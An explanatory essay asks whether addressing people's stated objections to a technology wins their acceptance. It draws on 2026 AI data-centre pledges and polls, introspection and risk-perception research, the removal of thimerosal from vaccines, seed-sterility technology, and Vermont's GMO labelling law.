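# Does Fixing People's Stated Concerns Make Them Accept AI?

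## What would it take for a fix to change someone's mind?

Researchers study why people support, tolerate or reject technologies such as nuclear power, genetically modified food and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). People who oppose a technology can usually give a reason, and companies and governments tend to assume that addressing that reason will end the opposition.

In 2026, companies made two clear attempts to address people's stated concerns about AI. Many Americans object to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI models, because they expect them to push up household electricity bills. In March, seven companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise to pay for all the power their data centres need. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), Senator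 Jon Husted said the pledge "solves the problem the people were worried about". Others fear that people will lose control of powerful AI. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that it focuses on independent audits and stronger internal controls.

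Husted plainly expressed the assumption that removing the reason people give for opposing a technology will remove their opposition. That might be right. There are decades of evidence on this from GMO food and nuclear power, but only a few years of it from AI.

### What counts as acceptance

A stated concern is the reason a person gives, in a survey or in public, for opposing a technology. A fix is a change to the technology, its rules or its labelling that is intended to remove that concern. Acceptance is willingness to support, permit, use or buy the technology. These need to be considered separately because a person can accept AI in one sense and reject it in another. An attitude is a judgement that the technology is good or bad, while policy support is what someone wants the government to allow, forbid or require. People may also use or buy a technology they disapprove of.

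Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, warn that thoughts, feelings and actions do not translate directly into one another. American data support this. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center and found that 49% use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (Pew changed the question in between, so the size of the rise is uncertain). Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% a positive one. Adults under 30, who stand out for their use of AI, were the most pessimistic age group. Whether Americans appear to accept AI therefore depends on whether acceptance is measured by use, as a company might measure it, or by expected effects on society, as a legislator might.

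Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 86% of Americans backed making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. This shows demand for the fix, but not what those people would think of AI once the standards were in place.

### The chain, and a formula for it

For the pledge on electricity bills to turn an opponent of data centres into a supporter, she has to be worried about bills and believe that the pledge works. The worry also has to be decisive, meaning that removing it would change her position even if all her other objections remained. And the pledge must not frighten people who were content before, some of whom may never have thought about their bills until a president announced that data centres would not raise them. That would be a signalling effect, in which people infer that something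 must be dangerous because a warning, precaution or payment accompanies it.

In percentage points, the chain comes to this:

**change in support = O × c × d × b − S × a**

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| O | Share of the public opposed | 45 |
| c | Share of opponents who cite the concern | 0.6 |
| d | Share of those citing it for whom it is decisive | 0.5 |
| b | Share of those, in turn, who believe the fix works | 0.4 |
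| S | Share of the public in support | 44 |
| a | Share of supporters whom the fix alarms | 0.02 |

Someone who looks only at the stated concern multiplies 45 by 0.6 and forecasts a gain of 27 points. But half of those people have other objections that would keep them opposed, which leaves 13.5 points. Two in five of the remainder believe the fix, which reduces the gain to 5.4. Alarm among supporters subtracts 44 × 0.02, or about 0.9, so the net gain is roughly 4.5 points, a sixth of the forecast.

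The gain is small because it is the product of several middling fractions, though none of the invented numbers is especially pessimistic. Doubling b, the share of relevant opponents who believe the fix, from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the gross gain to 10.8 points. Alarm matters little while the fix is credible. With b at 0.4, the fix would have to alarm about 12% of supporters to cancel the gain. If only one in ten of the relevant opponents believed the fix, the gain would shrink to 1.35 points. Alarm among just over 3% of supporters would then cancel it, and any more would lower overall support.

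The formula is bookkeeping. It leaves out the 11% with no settled view and treats opinion as all-or-nothing, though many people hold theirs by degrees. It also works only if each share is measured among the people who passed the step before, so b should measure belief among opponents with a decisive concern. They probably trust companies less than the average person does, so a figure for the whole public will tend to overstate the fix's effect.

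### Why a sincere reason may not be decisive

Suppose a man opposes a data centre because it will raise his bills and drain the local water supply, and either reason would be enough for him. If only one problem is fixed, he will still object because of the other, even though he was telling the truth about both.

In an invented group of 100 opponents, 40 object only to bills, 20 only to water use, and 40 to both, with either concern enough to keep them opposed. Fixing bills would change 40 minds, although 80 people cite them. Fixing water use would change 20, although 60 cite it. Adding these results suggests that both fixes together would change 60 minds, but they would change all 100. Testing one fix at a time can therefore underestimate the effect of a package. It can also overestimate it. An opponent who could tolerate any two of bills, water use and noise, but not all three, would change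 her mind if any one were fixed. Three separate tests would each count her as a convert, so adding their results would count her three times.

One person can object to AI for several reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), said his main concern was job losses, including his own, and then brought up *The Terminator* and its killer robots. A guarantee about trucking jobs might change his mind, but a pollster couldn't tell whether it would from his stated concern alone.

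### The data-centre pledge, link by link

Polls on data centres give a rough idea of how hard it is to pin down what would change opponents' minds. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by Courthouse News, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Since 72 and 64 add up to 136, at least 36% of opponents must have cited both electricity and water.

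But the pollsters had prompted them. Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026) explains that opponents heard three possible reasons and said whether any of them played a part. Gallup got much lower figures in April when it counted the reasons opponents volunteered. Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026) gives 18% each for the centres' energy use and water use, while the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* gives roughly 20% for utility bills and the cost of living. So c for electricity bills could be 0.72 or 0.2. With 65% opposed, the naive forecast is 47 points on the first figure and 13 on the second, and neither forecast accounts for whether the concern is decisive.

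The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans by the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. People who thought a nearby data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. Once Ansolabehere accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the link shrank by about half. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else he measured. That result is hard to interpret, because saying a data centre "would make life here worse" may be little more than another way of opposing it. Still, the halving suggests that concerns about electricity prices partly stand in for other concerns.

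Belief in the fix looks even weaker. The pledge is voluntary, as Inside Climate News notes in *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*, and it has no safeguards on water or air quality. Joseph Bowring, who monitors the electricity market across 13 states and the District of Columbia, told the outlet that even immediate action would take about two years to affect people's bills. The Rainey Center, a US policy group, found that only 15% of voters thought the voluntary commitment sufficient, and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. "Sufficient" is stricter than "it will work", so the 15% doesn't measure b directly, but it does suggest that 0.4 would be generous.

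### Four kinds of evidence

**Conditional questions.** A survey can ask opponents whether they would accept the technology if a named problem went away, as European pollsters did with nuclear power and radioactive waste. The question has people assume the problem is fixed, which sets b to 1, and asking only opponents leaves out alarm among supporters. The answers therefore estimate c × d, but they rest on people's predictions of their own future opinions, and saying yes has no consequences for them. Conditional questions are best at showing how many opponents rule out changing their minds even in principle, though some of those may simply not believe the premise.

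In an **information experiment**, researchers split a sample at random, give one group a description of the fix, and compare the two groups' answers. Because the groups are random, any difference larger than sampling error comes from reading the description. Respondents can disbelieve the description or be alarmed by it, and their answers can reflect this. But they read about the fix only once, usually without hearing a counterargument, and answer straight away. The Rainey Center reports that support for data centres swung by a net 31 points when voters learned that modern ones recycle water. If "net" means support minus opposition, 15 or 16 people in every hundred switching sides would produce that swing, because each switch adds a supporter and removes an opponent. The same message might not persuade people during a local campaign against a data centre.

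In a **natural experiment**, a real event affects one group of people and leaves a similar group alone, as when Vermont required labels on GMO food and other states did not. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group over the same period. Suppose opposition falls from 60% to 50% in the state with the new law, and from 58% to 54% elsewhere. The state's drop is 10 points, but 4 of those would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the law is 6 points.

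The estimate assumes that without the law both groups would have moved in parallel, which nobody can check directly. Similar movements in the years beforehand make this more plausible. A local scandal or advertising campaign at the same time would violate the assumption, as would national publicity about the law that changed minds in the comparison states. When the assumption holds, the method captures the whole effect of a fix as people experienced it, including any alarm it caused. It cannot by itself show which step between the fix and a change of mind failed.

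Repeated polls show whether acceptance moved over years, which is what governments usually care about. But they have no comparison group, so they can't show whether a fix caused the change, and trends reverse. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Someone who introduced a fix in 2024 could have claimed credit for the nine-point fall, but nearly all of it had reversed a year later. Good long-running polls are also scarce. In April 2025, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States (*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, 2025).

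Natural experiments with a good comparison group should get the most weight as evidence of what a fix did. They are rare for AI because few fixes have been in force anywhere for long, and much of the evidence is what people say in surveys.

### How worried people are in 2026

American opinion of AI is negative, and this result does not depend on one pollster's wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited respondents at random, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series. In June 2026, 52% of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by 2023 and has barely changed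 since. Part of the early rise may come from wording, because Pew described AI differently in 2021, as Roser notes.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

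More people report worry when a question is worded more mildly. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% said yes when pollsters asked in October whether there was a "high risk" of human extinction. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. Majorities saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) and leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%). Independent audits of AI companies might ease the worry about hacking, but they seem unlikely to reassure someone who expects to lose a job.

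## Are the reasons people give the reasons they object?

The forecast for the electricity pledge depended heavily on one invented number, the share of people citing bills who would change their minds if that worry went away. Some psychologists would guess a low number, because they doubt that people know why they hold their opinions. Others think people know well enough but use words like "risky" for things that engineers don't measure. The difference matters because a company that has misunderstood a reason can try a better fix, but addressing a reason that played no part in the opinion is wasted effort.

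### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence that people's stated reasons can be wrong comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewers suggested it.

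Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as a stranger would, by looking for a plausible cause. A stocking's position in a row doesn't sound like a reason to prefer it, so nobody mentioned its position. On this account, people report their reasons correctly only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

The stockings experiment is an odd model for politics, since the four products were identical and people had no good reason to give for their choice. Another of their experiments is closer to the question of whether fixing a stated concern changes people's reactions. In it, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage describing the baby's messy crib. Of those who had read the passage, 86% said it increased the scene's emotional impact.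 But removing it had no detectable effect, and average impact ratings for the two versions differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Students who hadn't read the passage also wrongly predicted that it would have increased the impact. Their mistake is a reason to be cautious about conditional questions, which also ask people to predict their own reactions.

People can also get cause and effect backwards. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and enthusiastic, and half saw one in which he was rigid and distrustful. His accent, looks and mannerisms were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students in the cold group insisted that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike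 him, when their dislike had made those traits irritating, so changing his accent would not have made them like him.

These experiments show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they turned out to be bad at guessing which influences would matter. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique of the stocking study, argues that sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that a person can be well aware of the process while ignorant of the causes. That may be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a company much, because a fix has to act on the causes.

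Stated reasons look more reliable in more recent experiments. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, that differed on nine attributes such as size or plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers compared each person's report with the weights that best explained their choices. On a scale from −1 to 1, the match averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did. So people seem to know something about their own reasons that an onlooker can't work out.

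But Morris and colleagues gave participants a list of attributes and showed them how these differed in every choice. A resident comparing two proposed data centres, one that would raise bills more and one that would make more noise, is in a similar position and can probably say whether bills or noise matters more to her. Someone who has disliked AI companies for years and then hears about a data centre is more like the students watching the cold teacher.

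### What people mean by "risky"

In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking people to score hazards on rating scales, which researchers call the psychometric approach. *Rating the Risks* compares how four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk: members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organisation), students, members of a local club, and risk experts. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, the club members ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky.

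The experts' scores tracked estimates of annual deaths so closely that "risk" and "deaths per year" seemed to mean the same thing to them. Lay people's scores tracked deaths only moderately, partly because lay people thought about catastrophes. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment from the same decade, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. That is an average of about one death every 600 years, not counting later cancers or smaller accidents.

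A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as one certain death. Lay people need not see the two as equal, and their ratings show that they cared about other things too. The researchers asked the groups to score each hazard on nine characteristics, including whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether it is familiar. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but lay people saw them as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreadful.

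The nine characteristics tended to go together, and a statistical analysis reduced them to two dimensions, dread and unknown, which Slovic described in a 1987 article in *Science*. Hazards score high on dread if they feel uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on people. They score high on unknown if they are new, hard to observe, slow to do damage and poorly understood by science. Dread mattered more, and the higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted strict regulation. A hazard that has killed almost nobody can still score high on both dimensions.

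Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who loathes nuclear power may rate it badly on every scale. Still, if dread is part of what they mean by "unsafe", a lower accident rate does little to address their concern. Letting their town inspect the plant, or refuse it, would come closer. A guide to risk controversies from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists lay people and experts "speaking different languages" and "solving different problems" among the sources of conflict. In these conflicts, people's stated reasons are genuine, but the fix addresses a different problem.

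### Liking first, reasons afterwards

In the same ratings, the more beneficial people thought a technology was, the safer they tended to think it was. In reality, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, since societies rarely tolerate something both dangerous and useless. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that the pattern in people's ratings was tied to how much a person liked the technology in general. They took this as a sign that people base both judgements on an overall feeling, a shortcut that Slovic and others later called the affect heuristic.

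Their data allowed another explanation. When a survey asks about risk, people may subtract the benefits and report what is left. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to separate the two accounts. They first put people under time pressure, on the theory that this makes them rely more on feeling. Among 54 Australian students rating 23 hazards, the average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.12 for students who could take their time and −0.37 for those who had about five seconds per item.

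In their main experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each technology, and then rated them all again. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four kinds of text, which presented the risk as high, the risk as low, the benefit as high or the benefit as low. Because each text covered only risks or only benefits, a student who reasoned strictly from the low-risk text would have no grounds for changing her view of the benefits.

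On average, students also changed their ratings of risks or benefits that the text didn't mention. After they read the low-risk text on nuclear power, its average risk score fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and its average benefit score rose from 5.25 to 6.02 even though the text covered only risk. Texts about benefits generally changed risk scores in the same way, except when they played down the benefits of nuclear power or food preservatives.

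Individual answers were less consistent. Each student read three texts, for a total of 657 attempts to change a rating. Only half of these attempts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, didn't change in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. So both ratings moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of all attempts. Students also rated everything twice in one questionnaire, so some may have guessed what the researchers wanted.

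Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the original experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and got the same result, except that playing down a technology's benefits did not make people think it riskier. They add that neither study shows that feelings cause the effect. A reader who learns that the government inspects nuclear plants closely might infer that the government thinks they are worth having, without feeling any warmer towards them.

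The low-risk text is the most interesting part of the experiment for anyone planning a fix, because it was itself an assurance about safety measures. It described heavy federal monitoring, regulators on site and plants built to resist accidents. It lowered the risk score by 0.87 points, though nuclear power stayed on the risky side of the scale, and it improved the benefit score by nearly as much. A fix can therefore do some good beyond the concern it addresses, but half the attempts failed to change even the rating they targeted.

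### Roots beneath the arguments

If opinions can come before reasons, something else has to produce the opinions. In 2017 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding proposed that people's stated objections to science are "surface attitudes" sustained by underlying fears, identities and interests, which they called attitude roots. According to a summary of the paper by Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, they sort the roots into six groups: ideologies and worldviews, conspiracy thinking, vested interests, the wish to express a personal identity, the need to belong to a social group, and fears or phobias.

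A man might say the evidence for climate change is weak when, according to Hornsey and Fielding, he may really object to the regulation that would follow if the evidence were strong. He therefore examines the evidence more harshly. Hornsey's later review, *Why Facts Are Not Enough*, calls this motivated reasoning. Better data gives him more to criticize. Hornsey and Fielding recommend working with the motive instead, for instance by telling him about jobs in clean energy, which they call "jiu jitsu" persuasion. They limit the claim to people who have already formed an attitude, and accept that evidence persuades most others. They also concede that people often have little insight into the roots of their own attitudes, which makes the theory hard to test by asking them.

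The most direct test comes from research on vaccination. Holford, Fasce and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement*, asked 1,250 people in Britain how far they agreed with dozens of arguments against vaccines, which earlier researchers had sorted under 11 psychological roots. People who agreed with one kind of argument tended to agree with all of them. If each kind had its own root, conspiracy theorists should have favoured the arguments about secret plots, and libertarians the ones about freedom. Scores for conspiracy thinking correlated almost as strongly with agreement with the whole list (0.59) as with agreement with the conspiracy arguments (0.60).

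Refuting one argument probably won't win over opponents who will accept any argument. But if every argument attracts the same people, nobody can tell from an argument which root lies under it, and jiu jitsu depends on knowing the root. Holford and colleagues did find distinct types of opponent, including a religious and traditional type and one marked mainly by free-market views, but they had to measure beliefs and personality to do so. The roots also vary by country. *Difficulties faced by physicians from four European countries in rebutting antivaccination arguments* cites research in 24 countries in which conspiracy thinking predicted reluctance to vaccinate everywhere, while a tendency to resist being told what to do predicted it only in some.

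Agreeing with arguments on a list is also much easier than thinking of one, as the gap between prompted and volunteered objections to data centres showed. One real reason can make many arguments believable. A woman convinced that health officials hide side effects has grounds to doubt what they say about ingredients, testing and dosage too, so she would agree with most of the list.

### Mercury comes out of vaccines

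Ratings and texts are limited evidence of why people object. A case in which somebody removed the thing people complained about would be better evidence, and the removal of thimerosal from childhood vaccines looks like one.

Thimerosal is a preservative, about half mercury by weight, that stops bacteria and fungi from growing in vaccine vials. In 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration calculated that some babies could receive more mercury from vaccines in their first six months than one federal guideline allowed. The guideline was for methylmercury, a different compound that stays in the body longer, and officials had no evidence that the vaccines had done harm. That July the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal as a precaution. By 2001 all routine vaccines for young children, except some flu vaccines, contained either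 no thimerosal or only traces.

Worry about vaccines did not go away. The share of Americans who told Gallup it was extremely or very important that parents vaccinate their children fell from 94% in 2001 to 84% in 2019 and 69% in 2024. Autism diagnoses, which campaigners had blamed on the mercury, kept rising after it was removed. Some campaigners turned to other objections. At the "Green Our Vaccines" rally in Washington in 2008, they complained about aluminium, formaldehyde and a schedule that they said gave children too many vaccines too soon. Others still objected to mercury. In 2025 a federal advisory panel appointed by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of thimerosal, voted against recommending the flu vaccines that still contained it.

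Mercury may have been a pretext, but there are several other explanations. Many worried parents had never been worried about mercury. The other major vaccine scare of the period began in 1998 with a paper, since retracted, about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which never contained thimerosal. Most parents had not heard of thimerosal before officials announced its removal, so the announcement may have caused much of the worry it appears not to have relieved. The section on assurances returns to this possible signalling effect. The fall after 2019 followed the Covid-19 pandemic and was mostly among Republicans, which suggests the cause was political and not concern about preservatives.

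Gallup also interviews different people each time, so its figures can't show whether individuals replaced one objection with another. A mother who feared mercury in 2000 could have been reassured by 2002, while a neighbour who had never thought about it became alarmed by aluminium. The case shows only that removing the ingredient did not end the campaign, and that the removal could not have answered the campaign's new complaints.

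### Seeds that would grow only once

Opponents of genetically modified crops had long warned that pollen would carry engineered genes into neighbouring fields and wild plants. In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company, received a patent on a way of making a crop's seeds sterile. Opponents attacked the technology, even though it would have helped with this complaint.

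The crop carries a toxin gene and a stretch of DNA that blocks it. Before selling the seed, the company soaks it in the antibiotic tetracycline, which triggers an enzyme that cuts out the blocking DNA. The plant grows normally, and the toxin gene switches on only late in the season, when it kills the embryos in the new seeds. The farmer can sell the harvest, but nothing will grow from it. Any engineered genes that escaped would, in principle, die out within a generation.

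Campaigners at the Rural Advancement Foundation International, a group that defended small farmers, called the method the Terminator. They objected that farmers who save seed from each harvest would have to buy new seed every season. Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in October 1999 not to sell sterile seeds. In 2000 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field tests until they had better evidence. No company has brought such seeds to market.

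A farmer could consistently fear both the spread of genes and the loss of saved seed, and seed sterility was a remedy for the first that made the second worse. Opposition to it therefore doesn't prove that nothing would satisfy the objectors. The developers had presented sterility mainly as a way to protect their investment in new varieties, and containing genes was a bonus that defenders stressed later. The containment was also imperfect. Any seed that the tetracycline failed to reach would produce fertile offspring, and pollen from treated plants could kill some of the seed in a neighbour's field.

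The ecologists worried about wild plants and the groups representing poor farmers were also partly different people. Because nobody planted the seeds commercially, nobody knows how many opponents would have dropped the gene-spread objection once the spread had stopped. The episode is weak evidence about whether stated objections are pretexts, but good evidence that a fix can lead to a new and sincere objection.

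### When the real objection is to the people making the promise

People who move from one complaint to the next also have a more general defence, which is that their complaints may all come from distrust of whoever offers the fix. From 1932 to 1972, US Public Health Service doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. The same agency co-signed the 1999 statement on thimerosal. A parent who knew that history and doubted the agency's word about mercury, and then about aluminium, would be reasoning from its record, and removing either substance would not weaken her reason.

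Attitude-root theory could classify a person's distrust of an agency as conspiracy thinking, and for some people that would be right. But if years of honest behaviour and outside checks would lower the distrust, it works like any other belief based on evidence, and the way to address it is for the agency to change its behaviour. If nothing the agency did could lower it, the distrust is acting as an attitude root. People who say they would object however small the risk may instead be following a moral rule that safety measures were not meant to satisfy.

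Nisbett and Wilson say people give accurate reasons when the cause is noticeable and plausible, and an electricity bill is both. But people would also give such a plausible reason if bills had nothing to do with their objection, as the students did with the messy crib, so plausibility alone can't show that bills are the real reason.

### A test for pretext

Following the same people before and after their stated concern is fixed would settle whether it was why they objected. Suppose researchers find 1,000 opponents of a planned data centre who cite higher bills, and use a list to ask them about every other objection they might have. The developer then gives 500 of them, chosen at random, a binding guarantee that their bills will not rise. In this invented example, 300 of the 500 believe the guarantee. A year later, 10% of the 500 support the data centre, compared with 4% of the other 500.

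The guarantee raised support by 6 points, but only 60% of people believed it. If it changed minds only by being believed, then bills were the deciding concern for about 10% of believers (6 ÷ 0.6). That assumption could be wrong if, for instance, some people changed their minds because they were flattered that the developer had approached them.

The later answers of the other nine in ten would show what kind of reason bills had been. Some will fall back on objections they had already listed, such as noise. Those people had several reasons, and a package of fixes might move them. If bills were a pretext, people would believe the guarantee, remain just as opposed, and start citing something that was not on their original list and that the guarantee could not have caused. If the local paper runs a story about water shortages, people in the comparison group will start mentioning water too, so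 only the extra mentions in the guarantee group would count as replacement. Even then, "pretext" may be unfair if it implies lying, since the students who blamed the teacher's accent were sincere.

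## Did labelling GMO food reduce opposition to it?

Until 2016 no American law required companies to label genetically modified ingredients in food, and campaigners argued that shoppers had a right to know about them. Labels address that complaint directly. In July 2016 Vermont became the only state to require them, so researchers could compare it with other states. They had no such comparison group when mercury was removed from vaccines.

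### What people wanted a label for

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 88% of Americans surveyed favoured labels. The US Department of Agriculture received more than 112,000 responses when it asked for comments on a national label in 2017, according to the Agricultural Marketing Service's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018).

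Nearly everyone supports GMO labels in surveys, but four states voted on them between 2012 and 2014, after food companies had spent heavily in opposition, and all four rejected them. *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020) lists the margins as 2.8 percentage points in California, 2.2 in Washington, 31 in Colorado, and 837 votes out of 1.5 million in Oregon. Support in surveys may not be enough to win a vote when a measure has opponents and would cost money.

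Many people also have a broader concern than missing labels. In 2018, 49% of Americans thought GMO food was worse for their health than other food, although a National Academies review of more than 900 studies had found no substantiated evidence of harm. A label helps people who believe the food is harmful avoid it, but doesn't address their concern about its safety.

Opponents of compulsory labels, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, feared that consumers would see the label as a warning. Supporters predicted that labels would reassure people by giving them some control over what they eat, and perhaps also by making companies look as though they had nothing to hide.

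Some tests supported the warning theory. In 2018 the International Food Information Council (IFIC), an industry-backed group, showed people a bottle of canola oil and asked about health concerns. Food Safety Magazine reports that 31% had concerns when the bottle had no disclosure, and 50% did when it had a government symbol for bioengineered food. Adding the words "may be bioengineered" raised this to 57%, so the vaguer disclosure seems to have worried people slightly more than the symbol alone.

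The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk also expected labels to alarm people. In a blog post, *GMO labels*, he says he became less sure after he and a colleague ran survey experiments in which the label itself neither raised nor lowered aversion to GMO food. He later joined the main study of what happened in Vermont.

### Four weeks of compulsory labels

Vermont's legislature passed its labelling law, Act 120, by 114 votes to 30 in the House and 28 to 2 in the Senate, and the governor signed it in May 2014. From 1 July 2016, packaged food with more than 0.9% GMO ingredients by weight had to carry the words "produced with genetic engineering" or something similar. The fine was up to $1,000 per product per day. On 29 July President Obama signed a federal law that overrode Vermont's.

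Vermont's compulsory label was a messy experiment that lasted only four weeks. Shops could sell old stock for six months, and manufacturers were safe from lawsuits for a year. Some firms stopped shipping to Vermont, and news reports said the supermarket chain Price Chopper would lose at least 3,000 products there. Campbell's, General Mills, Kellogg's and Mars said they would label their products in every state. Many labels stayed on packets long after the law had lapsed.

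Shoppers in the comparison states could therefore see some of the same labels. Adalja and colleagues call the wording on cereal boxes inconspicuous and think few people outside Vermont knew it was there. Even in Vermont, only about a third of adults in one survey remembered seeing a label.

### Where the 19% comes from

The best-known result is that labelling cut opposition to GMO food by 19%. It comes from *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018), which combined 7,871 answers from five rounds of surveys, three before the labels and two after. Kolodinsky's team telephoned Vermonters, while Lusk surveyed people in the rest of the country online in the same months.

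The two surveys asked different questions. Vermonters rated the use of GMOs in the food supply from 1 (strongly support) to 5 (strongly oppose). Other Americans rated their concern about GMO food as a health hazard in what they would eat over the next two weeks, from 1 (very unconcerned) to 5 (very concerned). The averages were as follows.

| Survey | Vermont: opposition | Rest of US: health concern | Gap |
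|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.741 | 3.188 | 0.553 |
| March 2015 | 3.775 | 3.335 | 0.440 |
| March 2016 | 4.012 | 3.162 | 0.850 |
| *Labels compulsory, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.474 | 3.360 | 0.114 |
| March 2017 | 3.715 | 3.188 | 0.527 |

Across all answers collected before the labels, opposition averaged 3.854 in Vermont and 3.229 elsewhere, a gap of 0.625. Afterwards, the averages were 3.617 and 3.273, a gap of 0.344. The gap shrank by 0.281, which is the raw difference-in-differences estimate. This is equivalent to 28 in every 100 Vermonters moving one step down the scale, say from "strongly oppose" to "oppose". Adjusting for age, education, income and party barely changes the estimate.

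The 19% comes from a version of the calculation that gives Vermont and the rest of the country separate trends over time. Opposition in Vermont was rising before July 2016, so this version compares the later surveys with the level opposition would have reached if it had kept rising. This doubles the estimated effect to −0.594. Kolodinsky and Lusk get 19% by dividing 0.594 by 3.077, the model's prediction for Vermont with labels. But a percentage fall is normally calculated from the starting value. The model predicts 3.671 without labels (3.077 + 0.594), which makes the fall about 16%.

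Neither percentage is very informative. The 3.077 is lower than any average in the Vermont surveys because it is the sum of four of the model's coefficients and leaves out the demographic and trend terms. The scale's starting point of 1 is also arbitrary, and if it ran from 0 to 4, the same calculation would give 29%. A 19% fall in an average score also does not mean that 19% of opponents changed sides.

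A more serious problem is that the estimate depends heavily on two of the five surveys. By March 2017, Vermont's average was within 0.03 of its March 2014 level, and the average for the rest of the country was the same as in 2014. The estimated effect comes from an unusually wide gap between Vermont and the rest of the country in March 2016 and an unusually narrow one in November 2016. The raw estimate shrinks to about −0.15 without the March 2016 survey and about −0.10 without the November one, and it disappears if both are dropped. These two surveys are the closest to the arrival of the labels, so there is no good reason to exclude them. But opposition in Vermont rose by 0.24 between November 2016 and March 2017 with no change in the law, so swings almost as large as the estimated effect can have other causes.

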